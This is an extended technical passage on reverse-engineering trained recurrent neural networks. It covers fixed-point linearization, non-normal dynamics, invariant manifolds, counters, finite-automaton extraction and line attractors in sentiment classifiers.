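Sussillo and Barak's sine-wave network is a good test of this approach because its state circles its fixed points at a distance. At each of the 51 frequencies, the fixed point at the centre of the oscillation has two unstable dimensions and 198 stable ones.

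The two unstable modes have complex eigenvalues $\alpha \pm i\omega$. A small displacement in their plane grows as $e^{\alpha t}$ and rotates by $\omega$ radians per unit of time, so with $\omega = 0.3$ it completes a revolution about every 21 time units. Sussillo and Barak compared $\omega$ with the target frequency at all 51 fixed points and found that the two agreed very well.

The Jacobian is $-I + WD$. The weights $W$ are the same for every frequency, so only the units' slopes in $D$ can differ. The constant input moves the fixed point, which changes these slopes and therefore the speed of rotation.

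The linear system can't explain the amplitude, though. Its eigenvalues have a positive real part, so it spirals outwards forever, and the nonlinearity must stop the growth. The linear term is at least twice the size of the quadratic one, but the quadratic correction could still be substantial, so the match across 51 frequencies is better evidence for the linear account than this ratio.

### When linearization misleads

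The usual justification for using the linearized system is the Hartman–Grobman theorem. It guarantees that the network's dynamics near the fixed point qualitatively match those of the linear system, meaning that a continuous and invertible relabelling of states, called a topological conjugacy, turns one into the other.

This guarantee is limited because, in continuous time, any two attracting fixed points in spaces of the same dimension are equivalent in this sense, even if trajectories converge to one a hundred times faster. The theorem therefore supports calling a point an attractor or a saddle, but the time constants and eigenvectors are accurate only where the quadratic and higher terms are small, which has to be checked separately.

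**Marginal modes.** The one-unit network $h_t = \tanh(h_{t-1})$ has slope 1 at zero, so the theorem doesn't apply there. The linearization predicts that the unit will store any small value forever, but a starting value of 0.5 falls to about 0.04 after 1,000 steps. The update $h_t = h_{t-1} + h_{t-1}^3$ has the same linearization, but its state moves away from zero. Smith and colleagues say that fixed points like these haven't seemed to cause major problems in practice. That is plausible for short tasks, where the drift has little time to build up.

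**States far from a fixed point.** In the sentiment networks, linearizing around the nearest fixed point to predict one step ahead gave an error of around 10%, and the errors accumulated over many steps. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) instead linearizes at every visited state. It compares how much the Jacobian stretches the state's direction of motion with the most it can stretch any direction.

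**Non-normal Jacobians.** A matrix $J$ is normal if $J^TJ = JJ^T$, and its eigenvectors are then orthogonal. If $J$ is not normal, a displacement can grow temporarily even though every mode decays. The displacement may be the sum of two large components that nearly cancel, and when one decays faster than the other, they no longer cancel as closely. The eigenvalues limit growth in the long run but not this temporary amplification. *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics* (2026) describes non-normality as typical of neural-network Jacobians.

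Fish and Bollt (2022), in *Non-normality, optimality and synchronization*, give an example in which temporary growth changes the outcome:

$$\dot{x}_1 = x_1^3 - 1.1x_1 + a x_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = x_2^3 - 1.1x_2$$

Both eigenvalues at the origin are −1.1 for every value of $a$. (The paper misprints them as −0.1.) From the same starting state, the system returns to the origin when $a = 4.5$ but escapes when $a = 10$. According to the linearized equations, a displacement in $x_2$ produces one in $x_1$ that peaks at 1.5 times its size when $a = 4.5$ and 3.3 times when $a = 10$. The larger displacement carries the state out of the basin of attraction, so a small perturbation can be enough to make the state escape even when the eigenvalues indicate stability.

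Training can make networks more non-normal. *Improved memory in recurrent neural networks with sequential non-normal dynamics* (2019) initialized vanilla RNNs with orthogonal weight matrices, which are normal. All the successfully trained networks became non-normal, with hidden chains that pass activity mostly in one direction.

In *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, Hannagan (2026) measured the effect in the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent image classifier with 4,096 neurons. With the model's memory held fixed, the largest eigenvalue magnitude at its fixed points had a median of 0.15, which suggests that disturbances almost vanish within a couple of steps. But the largest singular value, which is the most one step can stretch any displacement, had a median of 3.2 and reached 74. The ratio of the two was about 23, compared with about 7 when the recurrent part was untrained.

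The role of this amplification in the classifier is unclear. Hannagan used the Schur decomposition, which rewrites the Jacobian in perpendicular coordinates so that the eigenvalues lie on the diagonal and one-way connections above it. The eigenvalues made up only 2% of the matrix's squared size. The correlation between a neuron's position in the one-way chain and the time of its peak activity was only −0.08, which is evidence against the natural guess that the chain produces the waves of activity that travel across the model's neurons. *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space* (2026) tests more directly whether a network needs such connections by removing them.

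Analysts should at least report the largest singular value alongside the eigenvalues. If that value is well above one, they should also simulate the response to displacements of realistic size.

### Training a switching linear system with the network

Several linear systems together might cover a whole trajectory when one doesn't. Sussillo and Barak replaced their moving-average network with linear systems, using the one around the closest slow point at each moment. When a new pulse arrives, the network has to store it and shift the previous pulse into the place of the older one. The linear systems reproduced the storing with a mean squared error of 0.0067 and the shifting with an error of 0.074.

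Smith and colleagues leave the choice of point to the second network that they train alongside the RNN. In their Jacobian switching linear dynamical system (JSLDS), this "expansion network" $E$ takes the current linear state $a_{t-1}$ and returns a point $e_t = E(a_{t-1})$. The next state comes from linearizing the RNN there:

$$a_t = e_t + J_{rec}(e_t)\,(a_{t-1}-e_t) + J_{inp}(e_t)\,(x_t-x^*)$$

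The training loss has four parts. The first two are the task errors of the RNN and the switching system. The third penalizes points $e_t$ that the RNN's update would move, and the fourth penalizes differences between the two systems' states.

On the three-bit memory and context-dependent integration tasks, JSLDS followed the RNN through whole trials with less error than the standard method made in predicting a single step. Smith and colleagues repeated each comparison with ten random initializations.

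They also fitted a model containing JSLDS to 2,296 trials of recordings from 202 neurons in a monkey reaching through mazes. Although the model could switch between linear systems, its eigenvalues and eigenvectors were the same at every step of every trial, so a single linear system was enough for all 108 reaching conditions. Its main rotation frequencies agreed with those from jPCA, an established method for finding rotations in neural data.

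Joint training can change the RNN mechanism under study. The jointly trained three-bit memory used eight marginally stable points, typically with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of one, instead of the usual eight attractors with saddles between them. Joint training that started from the weights of an ordinary trained network led to the same arrangement. In the integration task, however, joint training left the arrangement of fixed points largely unchanged.

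### Reducing the network to a curved surface

Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, keep the nonlinearity and reduce the number of dimensions instead. They object that slow points depend on a subjective cutoff and that linearization isn't valid around them. They add that even around a true fixed point, the region where linearization is valid can't contain a second isolated fixed point or a limit cycle. The objection to linearizing around slow points seems too strong, since a Taylor expansion can be accurate for a limited time around any point, as the moving-average network shows. The restriction around true fixed points is a real limitation, because a decision or an oscillation usually involves a second fixed point or a limit cycle.

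The earlier two-variable system, which has a saddle between two attractors, illustrates their alternative. In the linearization at the saddle, the state moves away forever along a straight line of slope 0.37. The true path starts along that line but bends and ends at an attractor. This path is an invariant manifold, meaning that a state that starts on it stays on it. A one-variable equation for movement along the curve captures all three fixed points.

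In a large network, Marraffa and colleagues choose a few slow or unstable modes at a fixed point and look for the smoothest invariant manifold tangent to them, called a spectral submanifold. An algorithm called SSMLearn fits it to simulated trajectories:

$$h = h^* + V\eta + H\phi(\eta), \qquad \dot{\eta} = p(\eta)$$

The columns of $V$ span the chosen modes, and $\eta$ gives the position along them. The vector $\phi(\eta)$ contains squares, products and higher powers of the entries of $\eta$, which the fitted matrix $H$ combines to bend the surface. The polynomial $p$ describes the motion on the surface.

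They reduced a 100-unit network that judges one of two inputs, as in the task of Mante and colleagues, to a single variable. While the sensory input is on, two attractors represent the two choices, and an unstable point lies between them. Changing the input moves the unstable point, so the starting state falls in the correct choice's basin of attraction. The reduced model's normalized error on trajectories was about 0.03.

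This account differs from the one based on left and right eigenvectors. In one condition, the input's projection onto the curve pointed towards the wrong choice, but the network still chose correctly. Marraffa and colleagues derived the mechanism with constant inputs and treated noise as a small disturbance, so it is less clear that the mechanism would replace the eigenvector account when evidence fluctuates strongly.

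A 100-unit sine-wave network, different from the one of 2013, was reduced to a two-variable model with a limit cycle that attracts all trajectories on the surface. This model gives the size of the oscillation and explains why it is stable, which linearization at the central point did not. For a target of 1.9 Hz, the reduced model oscillated at 1.92 Hz and the full network at 1.91 Hz. However, the reduced model's normalized trajectory error was about 0.5, so it predicts the rhythm better than the exact state at a given moment.

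A 256-unit network that remembers an angle has a ring of slow points, which earlier work described as a ring attractor. The reduced model has only two fixed points on the ring, one stable and one unstable, joined by two trajectories. The network can hold an angle temporarily because its state drifts slowly, but nearly every state on the ring eventually reaches the stable fixed point.

To use the method, the analyst must approximately locate at least one fixed point and decide how many modes to keep. That decision is easier to defend if it is based on a large gap between the slow and fast eigenvalues rather than on a speed cutoff. The theory also assumes smooth dynamics, but a ReLU network's Jacobian jumps whenever a unit crosses its threshold.

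Eisenmann, Brändle et al. (2025) present a method for that case in *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs*. It starts from a saddle found by SCYFI, near which the stable and unstable manifolds are flat and can be computed exactly from the eigenvectors. It then carries sample points forwards or backwards into neighbouring linear regions and fits a new piece of the manifold in each. The stable manifolds of saddles form the boundaries between basins of attraction, so an analyst can use them to predict which disturbances would switch the network from one attractor to another. The method assumes that the update is invertible, because tracing a stable manifold requires running the network backwards.

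## Recognising discrete memories, counters and state machines

A network that stores one of several separate items needs a stable state for each item, and its inputs must be able to move it from one state to another. The three-bit flip-flop is a standard test of this kind of memory. Maheswaranathan and colleagues included it in their survey of thousands of networks.

### The three-bit flip-flop

The network has three inputs and three outputs. Each input is usually zero but occasionally pulses briefly to +1 or −1. Each output has to show the sign of the latest pulse on its own input and ignore the other two inputs. The three outputs have eight possible combinations of signs, so the network has to be able to hold any one of eight memories while its inputs are zero.

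Sussillo and Barak used 1,000 tanh units with random recurrent weights and trained them with FORCE, an algorithm that Sussillo and Abbott published in 2009. In this network, FORCE changed only the weights from the units to the three outputs. But the outputs also feed back into the network, so the effective recurrent matrix is

$$W_{eff} = W + W^{fb}W^{out}$$

Here $W$ holds the random recurrent weights, $W^{out}$ the trained output weights and $W^{fb}$ the feedback weights. Training therefore changed the network's dynamics by adding a rank-three matrix.

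The search started from 600 states and found 26 fixed points. Eight are attractors, one for each memory. Sixteen are saddles with one unstable dimension each, and the other two have four unstable dimensions each.

A useful comparison is three unconnected copies of the one-unit memory with $w = 2$. Each copy has two attractors and a repeller, so together they have $3^3 = 27$ fixed points:

| Unstable dimensions | Three separate units | Trained network |
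| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 12 | 16 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 |

The trained network clearly isn't just three separate switches, although the totals are nearly equal. The eight memories form 12 pairs that differ in one bit, and the separate units have exactly one saddle for each pair. In the trained network, some pairs of memories have more than one saddle between them. Sussillo and Barak contrast this with networks designed to store eight patterns. The zeros in the last column are less certain than the other numbers, because a numerical search can miss points.

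Each saddle's 999 stable dimensions form part of the boundary between two memories' basins of attraction, so a pulse should flip a bit only if it pushes the state across that boundary.

Sussillo and Barak tested the transition from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1) by gradually enlarging the pulse from 0 to its normal size of 1. As the pulse grew, the trajectory came closer to the one of the 16 saddles that governs this transition, until the network switched states.

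The same account predicts that decisions near the threshold should be slow, and the one-unit memory is an example. Its threshold for a one-step pulse is about 1.915. After a pulse of 1, the state is almost back at its old value in two steps. A pulse of 1.90 moves the state to −0.015, beside the repeller, and it needs about eight steps to return. After a pulse of 1.93, the state lands at +0.015 and also takes about eight steps to reach the other memory.

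The evidence for the saddles' role comes from one of the 24 possible one-bit transitions. Sussillo and Barak saw no obvious use for the two points with four unstable dimensions, although trajectories that start near these points seem to connect three memories.

### Counting by contraction and expansion

Counting requires more than a fixed list of memories. Consider a network that reads strings of $n$ a's followed by $n$ b's, written $a^nb^n$, one letter at a time and predicts the next letter. It can't predict when the a's will end, but after the first b it should predict the remaining b's and then the a that starts the next string. To do this, it must be in a different state for each $n$ when the b's begin, so no finite set of attractors is enough for every $n$.

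Wiles and Elman (1995), in *Learning to count without a counter*, trained 20 networks with two hidden units each on strings of the form $a^n b^n$, with $n$ up to 11. Both units oscillated, although the researchers had expected to find one whose activation changed steadily with each a. One unit converged towards a value during the a's, and the other moved away from a value during the b's. The best network was correct up to $n = 18$, and small adjustments by hand extended this to 85.

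Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman worked out the conditions for this mechanism in *A recurrent neural network that learns to count* (1999). Bodén and Blair restate these conditions and test them on other networks in *Learning the dynamics of embedded clauses* (2001). Each letter is a constant input with its own fixed points, so the analyst linearizes the network once for *a* and once for *b*.

While the a's arrive, the state approaches an attractor along an axis with an eigenvalue $\lambda_a$ of about −0.7, crossing to the other side at every step. The first b moves the state close to a saddle, and further b's drive it away along an axis with an eigenvalue $\lambda_b$ of about −1.4. If the displacement starts at $d$, then after $n$ a's and $m$ b's it is roughly

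$$d\,\lambda_a^n\,\lambda_b^m$$

If $\lambda_a\lambda_b = 1$, the displacement returns to $d$ whenever $m = n$, and a linear readout can use that to predict the next a. The attractor for a must also lie on the line through the saddle along which the saddle attracts most strongly. Otherwise, the jump from one region to the other adds its own displacement and makes the count wrong.

Bodén and Blair checked both conditions on 60 networks that count by oscillation. The mean eigenvalues were −0.68 and −1.42, and their product averaged 0.96. The attractor lay on the required line to two decimal places.

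The negative signs may help the readout by widening the range in which its threshold can lie. With eigenvalues of −0.7 and −1/0.7, the displacement one b before the end is $-0.7d$, on the opposite side of the saddle from the final displacement $d$. The nearest earlier state on the same side as $d$ is at $0.49d$, so the threshold can lie anywhere between $0.49d$ and $d$. With positive eigenvalues of the same size, the state one b before the end would be at $0.7d$, so the threshold would have to lie between $0.7d$ and $d$. Some networks count without oscillating, but Bodén and Blair found that they generalize poorly.

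A contracting counter fails at large $n$ for two reasons. The first is limited precision. Since $0.7^{45}$ is about $10^{-7}$, roughly the rounding error of a single-precision number near 1, larger counts become indistinguishable. The second is that contraction and expansion never cancel perfectly. In the linear approximation, with $\lambda_b = -1.42$ and a product of 0.99, the state is a full step behind by the time $n$ reaches about 35.

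Eigenvalues closer to −1 would leave more room for large counts, but they make the network harder to train, as Bodén, Wiles and colleagues explain in *Learning to predict a context-free language*. At −1, the fixed point changes from stable to unstable, a qualitative change in the dynamics called a bifurcation. One unit has to be just on the stable side during the a's, and the other just on the unstable side during the b's. A small change in the weights can put either unit on the wrong side, and the error gradient near the border is steep and irregular.

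On average, about 20% of their networks learned the task, and 60% did with the best settings. All of those that generalized used oscillation. Further training can also destroy a solution that a network has already learned. Four of Wiles and Elman's networks were correct up to at least $n = 12$ after two million inputs, but after three million, none was correct beyond $n = 11$.

Bodén and Blair trained networks that multiply inputs and states together instead of adding them, and about 15% of the successful ones learned another solution. The state spirals towards a fixed point during the a's and spirals outwards in the opposite direction during the b's. The rotation angles have to match, and in one example the eigenvalues are 0.44 ± 0.86i for a and 0.52 ± 1.12i for b, which correspond to rotations of 63 and 65 degrees per step. The outward spiral eventually merges with a closed loop around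 the fixed point, which limits how far the network can count.

Networks can also combine counters. *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting* describes networks that count up and down, and also copy and store counts.

### Counting at a constant rate

An LSTM can count in a simpler way. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, start from the update of a single cell value:

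$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde{c}_t$$

The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old value remains, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate $\tilde{c}_t$ the cell adds. When both gates are 1 and the candidate is +1 for a and −1 for b, the cell goes up by one for each a and down by one for each b, so it is back at zero when the counts match. The gates and the candidate only need to be at the ends of their ranges, where small changes in their inputs have little effect.

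A GRU can't keep all of its old value and add to it, because the same update gate controls both terms. Its state also stays between −1 and 1, as in a tanh network. Both networks can count over a limited range, but they need precise intermediate values. ReLU networks have no upper limit and can count with two units, one for each direction, but they are hard to train.

An ideal LSTM counter and a contracting counter look different in a fixed-point analysis. While the input is held at *a*, the ideal LSTM counter has no fixed point, because its cell value keeps rising. When the input leaves the count unchanged, every cell value is a fixed point, and the mode along this line of fixed points has an eigenvalue of exactly one. A contracting counter has an isolated attractor when the input is *a* and a saddle when it is *b*.

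Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten units to accept correct strings and reject incorrect ones. They used $n$ up to 100 for $a^nb^n$ and up to 50 for $a^nb^nc^n$, which needs two counters.

| Test | LSTM | GRU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $a^nb^n$ | correct up to n = 256 | accepts one b too many from n = 39 and rejects correct strings from n = 199 |
| $a^nb^nc^n$ | correct up to n = 100 | accepts 9 a's, 10 b's and 12 c's and rejects correct strings from n = 64 |
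| Accuracy on random $a^nb^n$ test strings | 100% | 87.0% |
| Accuracy on random $a^nb^nc^n$ test strings | 98.6% | 86.9% |

Plots of the LSTM's cell values showed one clear counting dimension for the first language and two for the second. The GRU's activations were much harder to interpret.

The LSTM's count still becomes inaccurate eventually because its gates don't quite reach 0 or 1. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a cell that rises by 0.99 for each a but falls by only 0.98 for each b. After 98 of each, the count is off by 0.98, the equivalent of one b. A forget gate slightly below 1 also limits how high the cell's value can rise. At 0.99, a cell that gains 1 per step levels off near 100.

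The cell values are good evidence for a counter because they match a mechanism that predicts where counting will fail. A description fitted to the activity is weaker evidence. *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot* (2026) analyses an LSTM that learned to count in a robot and reports units that respond to particular numbers. It also fits a linear system to the hidden states and finds that rotations account for 100% of the fitted dynamics. But jPCA, the method used, normally fits only rotations, which would guarantee that result. The fits also had $R^2$ values of 0.64 to 0.79 without pretraining and only 0.35 to 0.54 with it, so they leave much of the activity unexplained.

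### Counting down to a stop

Sequence models often have to count without further input to determine when to stop. *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* (Dräger, 2026) studies networks that read eight symbols and an instruction to repeat them two, three or four times. The network then receives zero input while it produces the copies and an end marker, so its state alone must determine when the marker comes.

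Dräger trained five tanh networks with 128 units and found that their states reflect how many outputs remain. A network with two copies left is in nearly the same state whether the instruction was three copies or four. On average, the distance between such states is 0.165 of the distance between states one copy apart, though at the worst count and position the ratio is 0.862.

An intervention gives stronger evidence. Dräger fitted a transformation that maps the network's state at the start of a copy to the corresponding state with one fewer copy left. Applied to new sequences, it made the network stop one copy early and produce the whole shortened output correctly in 94.4% of cases. Adding only the average change for the same count and output position worked in 72.8% of cases, so most of the change is common to all sequences.

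The fitted transformation acts on the entire state, so the result doesn't show that the count occupies a separate part of it. Because every sequence has eight symbols, the result also doesn't show whether the network counts copies or individual outputs. Training on sequences of several lengths would help distinguish the two.

The same task has a different solution in linear state space models, recurrent networks whose update has no nonlinearity. Dräger's models have 64 planes, and the state in each plane rotates by a fixed angle and changes in size by a fixed factor at every step. Without input, the end marker's lead over another symbol therefore has the form

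$$g_t = \sum_j A_j\,\rho_j^t\cos(\omega_j t + \varphi_j)$$

For plane $j$, $\omega_j$ is the rotation angle per step, $\rho_j$ the scaling factor, $\varphi_j$ the starting phase and $A_j$ the starting size. The contributions that depend on the repeat count largely cancel during copying and add together near the correct stopping time.

Rotating each plane by an independent amount left at least 99.9% of the copied symbols correct, but only 1.5% to 4.7% of the sequences stopped on time. The stopping time therefore depends on the relative phases. Given an instruction for three copies, the network produced one, two, four or five instead when Dräger added a multiple of one fixed direction to its first output state. Between 91% and 97% of these outputs were entirely correct, even though training never included one or five copies.

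### Phase codes for modular arithmetic

Phase can also store a running total. *Phase Codes Emerge in Recurrent Neural Networks Optimized for Modular Arithmetic* trained 90 continuous-time networks, each with 100 units, to report whether the sum of three input pulses is divisible by three. Each pulse stands for 0, 1 or 2. The networks differed in their nonlinearity, time constant, noise and random starting weights.

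Some of the networks learned a limit cycle. Between pulses the state keeps going round, and each pulse moves it forwards or backwards along the cycle by an amount that depends on the integer but hardly at all on when the pulse arrives. In the simplest version of such a code, the integer $k$ changes the phase by

$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{2\pi k}{3}$$

Adding three brings the phase back to where it would have been without any pulses, so the angle stores the sum modulo three.

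Because a search for fixed points misses cycles, the study measured a phase response curve. It applied a pulse at each point of the cycle and compared the later phase with that of an undisturbed run. The sum of the shifts measured for each integer predicted which of three clusters the network would end up in.

A phase code has no mechanism for correcting errors along the cycle. Suppose each pulse shifts the phase by two degrees too much. The three totals are 120 degrees apart, so after 30 pulses the state is halfway to the phase for the wrong total. Noise along the cycle also builds up. Networks that settle into an attractor after each pulse don't have this problem, as long as every pulse lands them in the right basin.

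Several of the 90 networks did use attractors. In one, they form a hexagon, and each pulse moves the state clockwise around it. In another they form a grid, and in a third they lie along a line. A fourth network oscillates quickly and finishes in nine clusters instead of three.

The task may be too short to show which of these networks learned modular arithmetic. With three integers, the total never exceeds six, so a network could store the plain total in one of seven states and output yes for 0, 3 and 6. Testing the trained networks on longer sequences would help show which ones do this, because a line of attractors, unlike a cycle, would eventually run out of states.

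### Extracting a finite-state machine

When a network has a finite set of distinguishable states, a table can describe everything it does. A deterministic finite automaton consists of a finite set of states, a starting state, an output for each state and a rule that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input symbol. The three-bit flip-flop is an automaton with eight states and six kinds of pulse, so its table has 48 entries, half of which change the memory.

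Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe a simple way to recover such a table:

1. Run the network on many strings and record the hidden state after every symbol.
2. Group the recorded states into $K$ clusters with k-means, which assigns each state to the nearest cluster centre.
3. For each cluster and symbol, count which cluster the network enters next, and keep the most frequent one.
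4. Merge clusters that no future input could tell apart, using a standard minimization algorithm.

If the number of clusters $K$ is too small, the transition table can look random even though the network is deterministic. Suppose the same symbol takes the network from cluster 1 to cluster 3 and from cluster 2 to cluster 4. If k-means merges clusters 1 and 2, the symbol seems to lead from the merged cluster sometimes to 3 and sometimes to 4. A larger $K$ fixes this but requires more computation, and minimization removes the duplicate states.

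Kolen raised a more basic objection in 1994. Two nearby states of a nonlinear system can move apart exponentially, so members of one cluster may end up in different places whatever clustering method is used. Wang and colleagues tested this on the Tomita grammars, seven simple rules for binary strings, each with a known correct automaton. One rule accepts only strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. They trained networks from random initial hidden states and found that the choice of initial state had very little effect on extraction. Some extracted automata even classified long strings more accurately than the networks they came from, which makes sense because an automaton's transition table doesn't accumulate small errors.

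This answers Kolen's objection for networks that learn regular languages, which a finite automaton can recognize. But the objection still applies to the counters for $a^nb^n$. Each b multiplies differences between their states by about 1.4, so states in one cluster soon separate. If adding clusters keeps revealing new splits, the network may not be a finite-state machine.

Training can make the clusters clearer. In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020), noise in the recurrent units during training led to separate clusters with deterministic transitions. One network trained on a Tomita grammar had eight clusters, which were then reduced to the smallest equivalent automaton. In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) extracted faithful automata for all seven Tomita languages. Extraction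 worked better when training continued after the network had learned the language perfectly, because the extra training compressed its state space.

In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) observed this compression during training. Their task was streaming parity, in which the network reports whether it has seen an odd or an even number of 1s, so two states are enough. They trained a network with 100 ReLU units on all sequences of up to ten symbols and extracted an automaton from it after every pass through the data.

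At first, the automaton grew into a tree with a separate state for every training sequence, which amounts to memorizing the data. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge. Once the automaton was finite, the network generalized to sequences of any length. Van Rossem and Saxe tested the network on sequences of up to 10,000 symbols.

Their explanation is that the output changes smoothly with the state. If two sequences require the same output and the network is right about only one of them, moving the other's state closer to the correct one reduces the error. In their simplified theory, two states merge if they require the same outputs after every possible continuation and

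$$C < N\,G^{\,n-m}$$

Here $N$ is the number of continuations in the training data, $n$ is the length of the shortest continuation and $m$ is the length of the shorter of the two sequences. The untrained network multiplies distances by a factor $G < 1$ at each step, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the architecture. Merging therefore needs enough data, small starting weights and long enough sequences. In the experiments, all 103,460 pairs of states that merged agreed on every future output.

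The condition also explains why a trained network can have more states than it needs. Equivalent states that belong to short sequences may never merge. Minimization hides this redundancy, so an analyst who wants to know what the network itself does should keep the unminimized table.

### From trained networks to programs

A transition table can be long even when the rule behind it is short. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIPS, a system that tries to find the rule and write it as a Python program. MIPS first searches for the smallest network that performs the task perfectly. It then changes the coordinates of the hidden state to make many of the weights zero or whole numbers without changing the network's behaviour.

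Next, MIPS tries to interpret the hidden states as bits or integers. In a one-dimensional example with states at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the states can be written as 0.2 plus 1.5 times the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5. After labelling the states, MIPS tabulates the network's update and output and looks for short formulas that reproduce the tables.

When the network adds two binary numbers, its hidden states form four clusters, which represent an output bit and a carry bit. The resulting program adds the digits one place at a time and carries the 1, much as a person would on paper. Michaud and colleagues used a verification tool to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly.

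MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that received examples of the inputs and outputs, solved 30, and 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved were beyond it. The results vary greatly between kinds of task:

| Kind of task | Solved by MIPS |
| --- | --- |
| Repeat the current or an earlier item | 7 of 7 |
| Sum all numbers, or the last two to seven | 7 of 7 |
| Bitwise logic | 4 of 4 |
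| Parity | 4 of 6 |
| Add digit strings in bases 2 to 7 | 1 of 6 |
| Keep a running sum modulo 3 to 8 | 1 of 6 |
| Divide a binary number by 3, 5 or 7 | 0 of 3 |
| Find the most frequent integer | 0 of 3 |

The overall success rate of 52% applies only to networks that work perfectly, because Michaud and colleagues dropped every task their networks couldn't learn. Almost half of the successes are sums or the recall of earlier items, which need no nonlinear rule. The method succeeded on binary addition and the sum modulo 3 but failed on the same tasks in every larger base or modulus.

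MIPS narrowly failed on some tasks. On the task of computing the difference between the absolute values of two numbers, noise and nonlinearity put a few wrong integers in the table. A person could still see the rule, but MIPS succeeds only if it finds a formula that matches every entry.

The search for integers also assumes that the states are evenly spaced, which is true of a counter that moves by equal steps, as in an LSTM. In a contracting counter, the states crowd together as the count rises, so MIPS would probably miss it even if the network counted correctly.

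Extraction failed for a more basic reason on the tasks of finding the most frequent integer. According to Michaud and colleagues, the networks solved these tasks with continuous variables, so there was no finite set of states to extract.

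## Recognising integrators and continuous attractors

An integrator is a network that keeps a running total of its input. The total can take any value within a range, so separate attractors can store it only approximately. An ideal integrator needs a continuum of fixed points.

### What a line attractor predicts

In a continuous attractor, as Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024) define it in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, every state is a fixed point and nearby states return to the attractor. An input can therefore move the state along the attractor to a new position, where it stays, and if noise pushes the state off the attractor, the state returns to it. A line attractor can store one number, a plane attractor two, and a ring attractor an angle.

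If a network integrates along a line attractor, four things should be true:

1. The fixed points lie along a curve, and moving along the curve changes the output.
2. At each fixed point, one eigenvalue is close to 1 (or to 0 in continuous time) and the other modes decay quickly. The right eigenvector of the slow mode points along the curve.
3. Inputs that favour opposite answers have projections of opposite sign onto the left eigenvector of the slow mode. Irrelevant inputs have projections near zero.
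4. The effect of each input lasts, so successive inputs add up.

None of these is enough alone, because a few separate attractors in a row would also look like a line in a plot of principal components, and a ghost also has one very slow mode.

### The sentiment networks

*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* tests these predictions on networks that read a review word by word and judge whether it is positive or negative. It covers four architectures (vanilla RNN, GRU, LSTM and a simpler gated network) and three datasets: 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 IMDB film reviews and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Its main example is an LSTM trained on the Yelp reviews.

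Two or three principal components explain about 90% of the variance in this network's states, while an untrained LSTM's states spread over many more dimensions. The search at zero input found about 500 fixed points along a curve aligned with the readout weights. A simulation gives separate evidence that the curve is an attractor, because states from the test reviews almost stopped moving within a few steps without input.

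The slowest mode has a time constant of about 1,000 words. The next two have time constants of about 100 words, and the rest decay faster. Yelp reviews average about 175 words, so by the end of a typical review the slowest mode still retains about 84% of the first word's contribution, while a mode with a time constant of 100 words retains only 17%.

To test the third prediction, the researchers took lists of positive, negative and neutral words from a bag-of-words classifier, a linear model that adds up one weight per word and ignores word order. At fixed points all along the curve, positive and negative words had projections of opposite sign onto the left eigenvector, and neutral words had projections near zero. The right eigenvector also lined up with the curve much better than random vectors did.

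A perfect line attractor with the same eigenvectors and input Jacobian everywhere would compute exactly what a bag-of-words model computes, a weighted sum of the words. The difference in accuracy between the two is therefore a rough measure of what the line attractor leaves unexplained:

| Dataset | Bag of words | Vanilla RNN | GRU | LSTM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yelp | 93.4% | 93.0% | 95.8% | 95.1% |
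| IMDB | 88.5% | 87.1% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 79.7% | 78.1% | 80.3% | 80.1% |

On Yelp, the GRU and LSTM score about two points higher than word counting, so they probably use some information about word order, such as whether "not" comes right before "bad". On IMDB, none of the networks beats word counting, so the accuracies give no evidence that they do more than count words.

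The linearized LSTM classifies whole reviews much less accurately than the LSTM because its one-step errors build up. But a linear model trained directly on the task is only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so the poor result comes from errors in approximating the LSTM rather than a limit of linear integration. The line attractor is still a good description of how the LSTM works, though the linearized equations can't replace the LSTM.

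The other combinations of architecture and dataset gave similar results, although the vanilla network trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation.

### From two classes to several

A choice between two classes needs only one running total. With $N$ classes, the decision depends on the differences between the class scores, so $N-1$ totals are enough. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues describe earlier work on text classification in which the attractor was an $(N-1)$-dimensional simplex, which is a line for two classes, a filled triangle for three and a solid tetrahedron for four.

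In January 2026 they reported that their own intent-detection networks don't follow this pattern. For seven intents, the theory predicts six dimensions, not the four or five they found. The fixed points were even further from the prediction. More than 25,000 starts led to only a handful of separate points:

| Network | Attractors | Saddles with one unstable dimension | Saddles with more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
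| Vanilla, 10 units | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Vanilla, 16 units | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| GRU, 10 units | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| GRU, 16 units | 3 | 3 | 1 |

A true continuum would have produced far more distinct points. A slow surface is harder to rule out, because the same cutoff of $10^{-8}$ is stricter here than under the sentiment study's definition of $q$.

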